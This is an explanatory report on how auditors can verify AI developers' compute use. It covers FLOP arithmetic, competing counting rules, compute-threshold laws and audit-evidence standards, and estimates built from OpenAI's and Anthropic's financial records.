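# Audit evidence for AI developers' compute use: transaction records and general accounts

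## What a compute audit has to establish

A compute audit is an independent check on how much computing work an AI developer has done, and sometimes on what the work was for. "Compute" means the work done by the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Several governments now attach legal duties to the amount of compute used to develop a model, and some developers publish statements about how they allocate their compute, so regulators and investors have reason to want independent confirmation of the figures. Few such audits are public, and knowledge of how to conduct one comes mostly from proposals, financial audit standards, and audits of comparable quantities in other industries.

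An auditor can draw on four kinds of evidence. General accounts, meaning the company's ledger and financial statements, record totals in money. Transaction records, such as invoices, contract orders and lines of cloud billing data, show the individual purchases and items of usage behind those totals. Technical logs, kept outside the finance department, show which job ran on which chips. A cloud provider can also reply directly to the auditor. The auditor should choose among these sources according to the claim being tested.

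### Four claims

The narrowest claim concerns a single training run. A developer states that it trained a model with, say, 8 × 10^24 operations, and the auditor has to confirm or correct that number, which determines whether the model meets legal thresholds. A correct total for the whole company is little help because it doesn't show how much of that compute went into the model.

A developer may instead state its total compute over a period, such as a financial year. This total covers finished models, failed experiments, service to customers, and chips the company reserved but left idle. Financial records come closest to being enough to verify this claim, because somebody paid for nearly all of the compute.

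An audit also has to establish how the total was divided among uses. A company might say that a fifth of its compute went to safety research (a compute allocation disclosure). An auditor can accept the total and still doubt that share, because the bill for a cluster of chips looks the same whether the cluster ran safety experiments or trained the next product.

The last claim is that the developer carried out no large run beyond those it declared. No single document can support this. The auditor has to find all the capacity the company could have used, subtract the declared uses, and show that the remainder is too small for a large run. If a partner lent the company a cluster free of charge and nobody sent an invoice, the auditor's total for capacity would be too low.

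### From chip time to operations

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is the count of those steps, and FLOP per second is the speed at which a chip performs them; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the count to the distance a car has travelled. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the workload achieves, and it always falls short of 100% because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. The quantities combine as follows:

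FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula in a worked example. The developer of an unnamed language model had reported 370,000 accelerator-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission took the chip's peak as 989 trillion operations per second and assumed 50% utilisation. Multiplying 370,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak rate and 0.5 gives just under 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission states as 6.5 × 10^23.

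On those assumptions, one H100-hour is worth about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, then takes about 5.6 million accelerator-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over three weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in several American state laws, takes about 56 million. If utilisation was 35% instead of 50%, the same 5.6 million hours would produce only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would fall below the European threshold, but the invoices would be identical. Invoices can establish the number of chips and hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but utilisation has to come from engineers' records.

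An H100's peak speed is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so the auditor must know which format the run used before choosing a peak. The auditor must also check that hours and utilisation cover the same period. If engineers measured utilisation only while jobs were running, multiplying it by reserved hours would overstate the compute used, because it would count idle hours as working hours.

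An auditor can also use the formula to test the negative claim. If 2 million H100-hours remain unexplained at the end of the year, they could have supplied at most about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, too little for a hidden run of 10^25. With 8 million unexplained hours, the maximum rises to 1.4 × 10^25 and the audit can't establish the claim. An auditor would want to assume high utilisation, since a developer hiding a run has no reason to run it inefficiently.

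A second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data instead of from chip time. For a dense large language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust the model. The European Commission applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. None of these figures comes from a bill, so agreement between the two methods gives an auditor some independent evidence, although the auditor still relies on the developer's word for P and D.

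### What to count

Either method requires first deciding which work counts toward the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had asked for a standard around 2022. It observed that large companies already logged compute by project and cloud providers already gave customers tracking tools, but that their methods differed, sometimes even between divisions of one company, which made compute hard to audit. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to build on those internal practices, much as accountants in different firms follow common principles.

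Three sets of counting rules have appeared since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published its recommendations in an *Issue Brief*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), presented at an academic workshop, proposes seven principles. The Commission's guidelines are the only official set, though they do not bind developers or courts. The three sets differ most on work surrounding the final run.

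| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Excluded | Counted | Excluded |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Excluded | Counted | Excluded where only staff's knowledge carries over |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one | Not counted | Counted | Excluded |
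| Generating private synthetic training data | No rule | Counted | Counted, including samples later thrown away |
| Work solely to reduce risk | No rule | Excluded, with a written justification | Evaluations and red-teaming excluded |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | Reasonable estimates, with reasons | 30% of the reported estimate |

The Forum argues for its exclusions on the grounds that the extra operations contribute nothing to the finished model. Recomputation, for instance, repeats a calculation whose result would otherwise have been kept in memory. Casper and colleagues worry that if crossing a threshold brings duties, developers will move work into whatever category the rules leave out. Their main example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's widely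 quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, a model from which V3 partly learned. They also cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting the compute used to train the teacher. The final text of July 2025, however, requires a developer to count the operations a teacher performs in producing private synthetic data, but lets it leave out the far larger amount of compute used to train that teacher.

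In an invented case, a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the final run, 1 × 10^24 on private synthetic data, 1.5 × 10^24 on branches it abandoned and 4 × 10^24 on a teacher model. If the abandoned branches contributed nothing to the model except what staff learned from them, the Commission's rules count only the final run and the synthetic data. The total is then 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Under the seven principles, all four items count and the total is 14.5 × 10^24. Both totals are arithmetically correct, so readers learn very little from an audited total unless the auditor names the rule used.

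The Commission's tolerance adds to the uncertainty, because developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An honest report of 9 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true amount of 11.7 × 10^24, and the true amount could be over the threshold whenever the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin makes sense for developers, who often have to estimate before training ends, but an auditor working afterward doesn't need it and could agree a tighter one.

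Recomputation can make two estimates of a training run's compute disagree. Chips perform the repeated operations, but engineers only sometimes include them when measuring utilisation. If an auditor multiplies chip time by a utilisation figure that includes them, the total will be higher than 6 × P × D, even if nobody has misreported anything.

The most useful of the seven principles for an auditor is the one that calls for an itemised report. For each separate activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, Casper and colleagues want the developer to describe the activity and its purpose, explain any reliance on open resources, justify any claim that the activity served only to reduce risk, justify its estimates, show the calculation, and state the resulting cost and compute. An auditor can check an entry such as "fine-tuning, March, 400,000 accelerator-hours, $1 million"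 against an invoice and a job log, but has nothing to check a single total against. Stating cost and compute separately also helps, because a developer that buys answers from another company's model seldom knows how much compute they took, but the price is on the bill. Casper and colleagues concede that reports this detailed burden developers and put sensitive information in regulators' hands.

### The rules that create the need

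In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the system. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, and under the guidelines it should estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins. The notification should give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. Under the guidelines, they do not have to submit invoices or logs with the notification. A developer whose own estimate falls below the threshold sends no notification, though the Commission expects it to keep monitoring its compute use. The Commission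 can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so neither law makes a developer that places itself below the threshold submit its count to an outside auditor.

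Illinois does require an audit. Its SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue over $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Those reports do not have to state training compute, and the sections on frameworks, audits and incident reporting do not require developers to keep compute records. The auditor does get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. This arguably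 includes training records, because the amount of compute determines which models the Act covers, but legislators did not name them.

The European rules require a compute figure but no independent audit of it, and the annual audit that Illinois will have need not test the figure either. An auditor who wants to confirm a developer's compute use will therefore probably have to negotiate more access to records than these requirements guarantee.

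### What auditors accept as evidence

The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which come from financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. It wrote them for financial statements, so they apply to compute only by analogy, but most of the reasoning still applies.

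The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information on which an auditor bases a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of misstatement is higher, but adding more of the same evidence does not make up for poor quality. For example, ten thousand screenshots of a developer's own usage dashboard would all repeat any error in the dashboard.

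Evidence is relevant if it bears on the particular claim being audited. A genuine invoice for 10,000 chips is relevant to total compute but almost irrelevant to the share used for safety research. The likely direction of error also matters. A developer near a legal threshold has a motive to understate its compute, while one that advertises its safety work has a motive to overstate the compute used for it, and a procedure that detects one kind of error may not detect the other.

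The PCAOB roughly ranks audit evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company ranks above evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents rank above copies and scans. An outsider usually gains less from a false figure, and anyone who handles a document before it reaches the auditor could alter it. A cloud provider that owns a stake in the developer it bills is therefore less independent than its position outside the company suggests. Answers from the company's staff also count as evidence, but they are never sufficient on their own.

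Most compute evidence is hard to place in this ranking because it comes from outside the developer but passes through the developer's systems before reaching the auditor. A newer paragraph of the standard, .10A, covers such evidence for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (WICPA, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, 2025). The auditor must learn where the electronic information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes. The PCAOB's staff guidance, *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, gives an easy example in which vendors send PDF invoices and the company stores them as received. A cloud billing file that engineers have filtered, relabelled by project and saved as a spreadsheet would require much more work.

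The international counterpart, ISA 500, also requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. The IAASB (2026), the board that issues it, published a draft revision on 5 August with a new definition of audit evidence for digital records and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability. Comments are open until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the fourth quarter of 2027, so for now auditors work under the existing text.

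How much evidence is enough also depends on the kind of conclusion the auditor has agreed to give. For reasonable assurance, the auditor needs a high level of confidence, short of certainty, and states that the reported compute is correct in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly questions to staff and comparisons of totals, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figure is wrong. (Researchers have proposed separate assurance levels for AI audits.) Limited assurance may be enough for a company's annual total, but it gives almost no support to the claim that no undeclared run took place, because an auditor who checks so little would be unlikely to notice one.

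### Five ways a compute figure can be wrong

Auditors break a claim into smaller ones, called assertions, and test each separately. The PCAOB lists five broad categories, including occurrence and completeness, and lets auditors use others that suit the work. International standards list accuracy, cut-off and classification separately, and these narrower categories are more useful for auditing compute.

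Occurrence means that what the company recorded really happened. If a developer reports 3 million accelerator-hours of safety research, the auditor picks some of the recorded jobs and looks for outside evidence that they ran. Completeness means that the record leaves nothing out, for example a subsidiary's contract with a second cloud provider. To test completeness, the auditor must start from a source outside the record, such as a provider's list of customers' clusters, and compare it with the record, because checking only the recorded entries won't reveal missing ones.

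Accuracy means that the amounts are right. It fails if a clerk types 12 million hours instead of 1.2 million, or if an engineer uses the peak speed of the wrong chip. Cut-off means that usage is recorded in the right period. A training run from 20 December to 10 January belongs partly to each year, and a January invoice may well cover December's usage. Classification means that usage is recorded in the right category, and any claim about how a developer divides its compute depends on it. An experiment that improves a product and also reduces some risk could go in either category, and the developer chooses which.

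The negative claim depends almost entirely on completeness, the assertion for which a company's own records are the weakest evidence.

### From invoice to financial statement

The choice between general accounts and transaction records depends largely on which details accountants leave out when they turn the records into accounts. Suppose a developer rents 2 million accelerator-hours in December at $2.50 each (both numbers are invented). The provider's meters record the usage, and on 4 January the developer receives an invoice for $5 million listing the chip type, region and hours.

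Accounts-payable staff compare the invoice with the contract order and the usage report. They then assign the invoice an account code, such as "cloud computing, research", and a cost centre, which identifies the team that will bear the expense. The general ledger entry adds $5 million to the expense account and $5 million to what the company owes its suppliers. When the company pays, the debt and the cash balance both fall by that amount. Because the chips ran in December and the invoice came in January, accountants also enter an estimate of the cost, called an accrual, in December's books and reverse it once the invoice arrives. A careless reader of the ledger could count the usage twice or place it in the wrong year.

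At the end of the period, the accountants total each account and combine the totals into the few lines of the income statement. The $5 million appears with salaries, software and laboratory costs in a research and development line of, say, $900 million. If the staff had chosen a code for customer service at the start, the spending on the same chips would have appeared in the cost of revenue.

The ledger entry usually omits the hours and chip type shown on the invoice, though an attachment may include them. Combining the accounts then removes the supplier's name. An auditor can trace the $900 million back to the account, then to the ledger entry and the invoice, if the company kept the reference numbers that connect them.

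## General accounts: what ledgers and financial statements show about compute

Accountants record the cost of a developer's chips under several headings, depending on what the chips were used for. For example, Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with data-centre capacity, charged it $17.2 billion for 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, $527 million under sales and marketing, and $42 million under general and administrative expenses. The journalist Zitron (2026) published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited financial documents he had seen. The Financial Times confirmed them independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*.

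Even the $42 million could matter to a compute audit. At $2 an hour, it would rent 21 million accelerator-hours, which at 50% utilisation is enough for a run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. The money was more likely spent on office software, but an auditor can't confirm that from the account's name. An auditor with access to the ledger should therefore search for every payment to a cloud provider, chip seller or data-centre owner, under any account code, instead of adding up the accounts labelled "compute".

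### Where compute sits in the books

| Place in the accounts | What goes there | Relation to compute used in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development expense | Rented compute for training and experiments | Close in time, but mixed with salaries, data and software |
| Cost of revenue | Compute for serving paying customers | Close in time, but may leave out free users |
| Equipment and depreciation | Chips the developer buys, with the cost spread over several years | Weak, because depreciation is usually the same whether the chips run or not |
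| Leases | Chips or buildings the developer controls under a contract | Shows capacity held, with part of the cost sometimes recorded as interest |
| Prepayments | Money paid for capacity not yet delivered | None until delivery |
| Purchase commitments | Future purchases the developer has promised to make, listed in the notes | None, though they show where future capacity will come from |

American accounting rules make companies expense most research costs in the period they arise, so the research and development line follows rented compute fairly closely in time. But the line combines compute with other costs. OpenAI's was $19.18 billion for 2025, and Microsoft's charges made up 55% of it. The rest covered salaries and other costs, possibly including compute from other suppliers, and the published figures don't separate them.

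The accounting distinction between research and cost of revenue also doesn't match the technical distinction between training a model and running it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a share offering in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers, while research and development covers training and staff's own use of Claude. If an employee and a paying customer sent the same request to the same chip, the employee's request would count as research and development and the customer's as cost of revenue. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to classify doubtful costs as research, because a lower cost of revenue makes each sale look more profitable.

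Leases can move part of the cost of compute out of operating expenses. Under US rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of identified equipment, such as a particular set of racks, for a period. The customer then records an asset and a debt. In a finance lease, which resembles a purchase on credit, the annual cost is a gradual write-down of the asset plus interest, and the interest is reported outside operating expenses. Anthropic has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for Google-designed TPU chips, with rent of about $161.2 billion "excluding interest". Someone comparing the cost of these chips with that of rented cloud capacity would have to add the interest back.

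Developers may pay for compute before or after they use it or record the expense. If a developer pays $300 million in December for capacity that arrives in March, the payment is an asset (a prepayment) until then. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about a fifth of the year's charges. An auditor who measured compute by cash payments could therefore have put a large amount of usage in the wrong year.

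Timing errors are unusually serious for companies whose spending is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If that growth is steady, December accounts for about 15% of the year's spending, compared with 8% at a company with flat spending.

Purchase commitments cover future years and can far exceed current use. Anthropic's minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, but that increase doesn't show how much compute it used in those months. Commitments do help an auditor check whether compute records are complete. The prospectus names about nine suppliers, with contract periods for most of them, and the auditor could ask each one to confirm what it delivered. The list doesn't cover every deal, though, because Anthropic also mentions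 some it doesn't describe.

Anthropic recognises its compute expenses "as compute becomes available to us". The expense therefore measures the capacity suppliers made available, so a cluster costs as much for a month idle as for a month at full speed.

### From dollars to accelerator-hours

An auditor who has only a spending figure can estimate chip time from it:

accelerator-hours = spending × share spent on accelerators ÷ average price per accelerator-hour

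The $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for research gives a sense of how precisely spending can be converted into compute. Zitron believes this money most likely paid for training. For illustration, this estimate assumes that all the chips were H100s and that accelerators made up 70 to 90% of the bill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, used a price range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour in its work on OpenAI. At those prices, the money would have bought between 2.5 billion and 6.4 billion accelerator-hours.

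Converting hours to operations widens the range again. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the same $10.59 billion corresponds to between 1.3 × 10^27 and 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP, a sixfold range even though the dollar amount is exact.

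Price is probably the hardest input to obtain. Large customers negotiate confidential discounts, so an auditor who divides spending by the public list price will get too few hours. One developer can also pay very different prices at the same time. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the quarter were about $9.9 billion. If all of that went on compute hours, the long contracts cost $2 an hour, the short ones cost $3, and the whole $5 billion fell in that quarter, Anthropic bought about 4.1 billion hours. Dividing the full $9.9 billion by $2 would give 4.95 billion, an overstatement of 20%.

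Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, and its filing doesn't divide the spending among them. These chips do different amounts of work per hour, so an auditor couldn't convert even a correct total of hours into FLOP without that breakdown. Storage, networking and ordinary processors also often share an account with accelerators. If they make up a quarter of the bill and the auditor doesn't subtract them, the estimate of accelerator hours will be a third too high.

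Minimum payments also push the estimate above actual use. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. For a developer with such contracts, the formula estimates the hours reserved. Subtracting idle hours requires usage data.

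Credits have the opposite effect. If a cloud provider gives a developer $50 million of free usage, the developer's accounts may show little or no expense even though the chips ran. Compute received in exchange for shares should in principle appear at fair value. That value is hard to establish when the supplier is also an investor, because a supplier that charges too much for compute can make up for it by paying more for the developer's shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) noted that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $10.4 billion loss outside its operating expenses, mostly from recognising assets and liabilities in its financing agreements with partners. An auditor would want to read those agreements to see whether any changed the price of compute.

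Revenue sharing can distort the supplier's accounts as well. According to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but that figure includes the share of its own sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft. An analyst who divided the whole figure by a price per hour would overestimate how much compute Microsoft supplied. The published breakdown of OpenAI's accounts doesn't show where it recorded those payments, so they may be mixed with its compute spending too.

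### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI in 2024 is the most careful public attempt to work out a developer's compute from its finances. The spending figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that The Information and The New York Times later described. OpenAI put its spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference compute (running finished models to answer requests), and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" (spread) over several years. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud spending covered nearly all of its compute.

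Epoch AI first had to undo the amortisation. It assumed a two-year schedule, which turned the $1 billion into $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024. A three-year schedule would have given $3 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished training from research, so Epoch AI then combined them into a single figure of $5 billion for research and development compute.

It estimated the cost of final training runs separately, from technical evidence. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, because a model comes out some months after its training. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it combined ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days of training, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The range for the number of chips was based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Multiplying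 the midpoints gives about 214 million chip-hours and $480 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

For the other models, Epoch AI converted estimated FLOP to dollars. It estimated GPT-4o at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Sora Turbo, a video model, at between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a hundredfold range.

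The final runs cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of research and development compute. Most of the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At $2 an hour, $4.5 billion buys 2.25 billion accelerator-hours, enough at 50% utilisation for 400 runs of 10^25 FLOP. There is no reason to think OpenAI carried out an undeclared run, but an auditor could not rule one out from these spending figures.

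Epoch AI warned that the figures were not completely reliable, partly because they included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The audited accounts that Zitron later saw are compatible with them. OpenAI reported $7.81 billion of research and development expense for 2024 and $2.65 billion of cost of revenue. These totals are large enough to include $5 billion and $1.8 billion of compute, respectively, but they could also have included quite different amounts.

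Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. This time they took the research compute spending from the companies' prospectuses: $141 million over a year for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Final runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6 to 24%.

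Z.ai's figure also covers only fees to outside compute providers. The company's prospectus doesn't separately report spending on hardware that it owned and used for research, so an auditor would need to obtain that amount. Denain and Wu add that their percentages measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

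### What developers' own accounts have disclosed since

Anthropic's prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November, is the fullest public account of a large developer's compute spending so far. OpenAI filed confidentially and has postponed its offering to 2027, so the leaked accounts remain the best source on its spending.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Total operating expenses |
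|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | Not compared here |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.81 billion | $34.50 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on an earlier confidential version. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware roughly divided the total. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27%. Free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The filing gives no finer breakdown because Anthropic manages all its compute as one pool and doesn't explain how it divides the pool among uses. The accounts give no figure for safety research or for any single model.

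SEC rules require a company going public to include audited annual statements in its prospectus, but generally allow statements for part of a year to be unaudited. The total for 2025 should therefore be based on audited accounts, while the 2026 figures may have had only a lighter review. The auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes. A compute figure that appears only in management's discussion, elsewhere in the prospectus, has weaker backing, so anyone relying on the figure should check where it appears.

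The filings allow a rare check of earlier estimates. Using press reports, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a total 7% below the $7.33 billion in the prospectus. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had cited a projection of about $9 billion for research and development compute in 2025. Microsoft's research charges alone came to $10.59 billion, so if Zitron is right about what those charges covered, the projection was at least 15% too low. Outsiders can apparently estimate a developer's annual spending fairly well, but these comparisons don't show whether the conversion to hours works.

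OpenAI's case allows one rough check on that conversion. At $2 an hour per H100, the whole $17.2 billion from Microsoft would have kept about 980,000 H100s running all year. Epoch AI derived a figure equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. The two figures are compatible if the disclosed capacity is for the end of the year and OpenAI expanded quickly during 2025. But the comparison is too rough to reveal a missing cluster of 100,000 chips.

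### How far an existing audit helps

General accounts are useful for a compute audit because they cover the whole company, including every subsidiary it controls, while an invoice covers one supplier and a workload log covers one system. For example, leaked billing figures relayed by OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* put Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Its total compute expense for those months was about $4.4 billion, judging by the increase that Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported from the amended prospectus. An auditor who had perfect records from Amazon but didn't know about the other suppliers would have missed about 40% of the spending.

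The accounts also have to agree with the developer's bank balances, which an auditor can get directly from the bank, so any payment to a supplier has to appear somewhere in the ledger. To keep a rented cluster entirely out of the books, a developer would need to pay from an undisclosed account or find a provider that charged nothing. Published statements are free to read, and sharing the ledger reveals little about how a model works. In many cases, a financial auditor has already examined the totals.

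A compute auditor should ask to see the financial auditor's work on cloud expenses before relying on it, because the audit opinion alone doesn't show how much of that work took place. The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits each year, and in its 2024 inspections it found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest American firms was 20%. These rates exaggerate the problem in one way, since inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

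Materiality is a bigger obstacle. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to affect an investor's decision, and for a loss-making company a common rule of thumb sets that size at 0.5 to 1% of total expenses or revenue. OpenAI's expenses in 2025 were $34 billion, so an auditor using even the lower percentage would tolerate an error of $170 million. That would pay for 85 million accelerator-hours at $2 an hour, or about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is above the threshold in the American state laws. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would cost about $11 million, or 0.03% of OpenAI's expenses. The tolerated error also grows with the company, while the legal thresholds are fixed.

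Under SEC guidance, auditors should consider the nature of an error as well as its size, so a small misstatement that hides a breach of the law can be material. They also usually set lower materiality limits for individual accounts. But an undeclared training run doesn't have to involve any accounting error. If the developer pays the invoice and records it as research, the accounts are correct, and a financial auditor has no reason to ask which model the chips trained. A compute auditor therefore needs a separate materiality limit, set in accelerator-hours or FLOP and well below the compute threshold being checked.

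### Compute outside the group

Consolidated accounts combine a parent company's finances only with those of the businesses it controls. Control usually means a majority of the votes, though it can also come from contracts that give the parent the power to direct a business and most of its gains or losses. If a developer owns 40% of a joint venture that trains a model on 20,000 chips, the developer's accounts will normally show one line for the value of the investment and one for its share of the venture's profit or loss, but no line for the venture's spending on compute.

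Partners can also run a developer's models as part of their own business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes inference on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft from OpenAI's own compute, and Epoch AI's $1.8 billion inference figure for 2024 presumably excludes it too. The omission may be right for a claim about how much compute OpenAI used, but it is a serious gap if the claim covers all the compute used to run OpenAI's models. The auditor therefore has to establish which claim the developer is making.

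Outside investors often own the buildings and equipment. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC, for example, will together own a platform developing data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counted nearly $50 billion of debt financing tied to Anthropic's expansion, yet the company's own debt at the end of September was $6.2 billion, so most of the borrowing must be on other companies' books. Anthropic's rent or cloud fees will still show that it uses the sites once they open, but an auditor who started with its list of owned equipment would find very little of the capacity.

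A developer that belongs to a larger group can train on chips that another part of the group owns, as Google DeepMind can at Google. If one division charges the other, consolidation cancels the charge, because a group can't earn revenue from itself. The published accounts then show only the group's depreciation and running costs for all its businesses. Epoch AI's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how each group divides its compute. An auditor would need the internal management accounts, which record charges between divisions. The financial auditor may not have tested those accounts closely, because the charges don't affect the group's total.

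### The new American rule on expenses

A new US accounting rule, ASU 2024-03, will make public companies' income statements somewhat more informative. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in November 2024. In a note to the accounts, companies will have to break down each main expense line into purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, and amortisation of intangible assets, and describe the remainder in words. The rule applies to annual reports for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so a company whose financial year is the calendar year will first comply in its 2027 report, published in early 2028.

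The rule has no separate category for compute, so fees for cloud capacity will fall into the remainder, together with data licences, outside contractors and software. A reader could still calculate an upper limit on spending on rented compute. If OpenAI's $19.18 billion research line for 2025 had included $6 billion of pay and $500 million of depreciation (both invented figures), rented compute could have been at most $12.68 billion. For a developer that buys its chips, the depreciation figure would cover those chips, but also laptops and office buildings.

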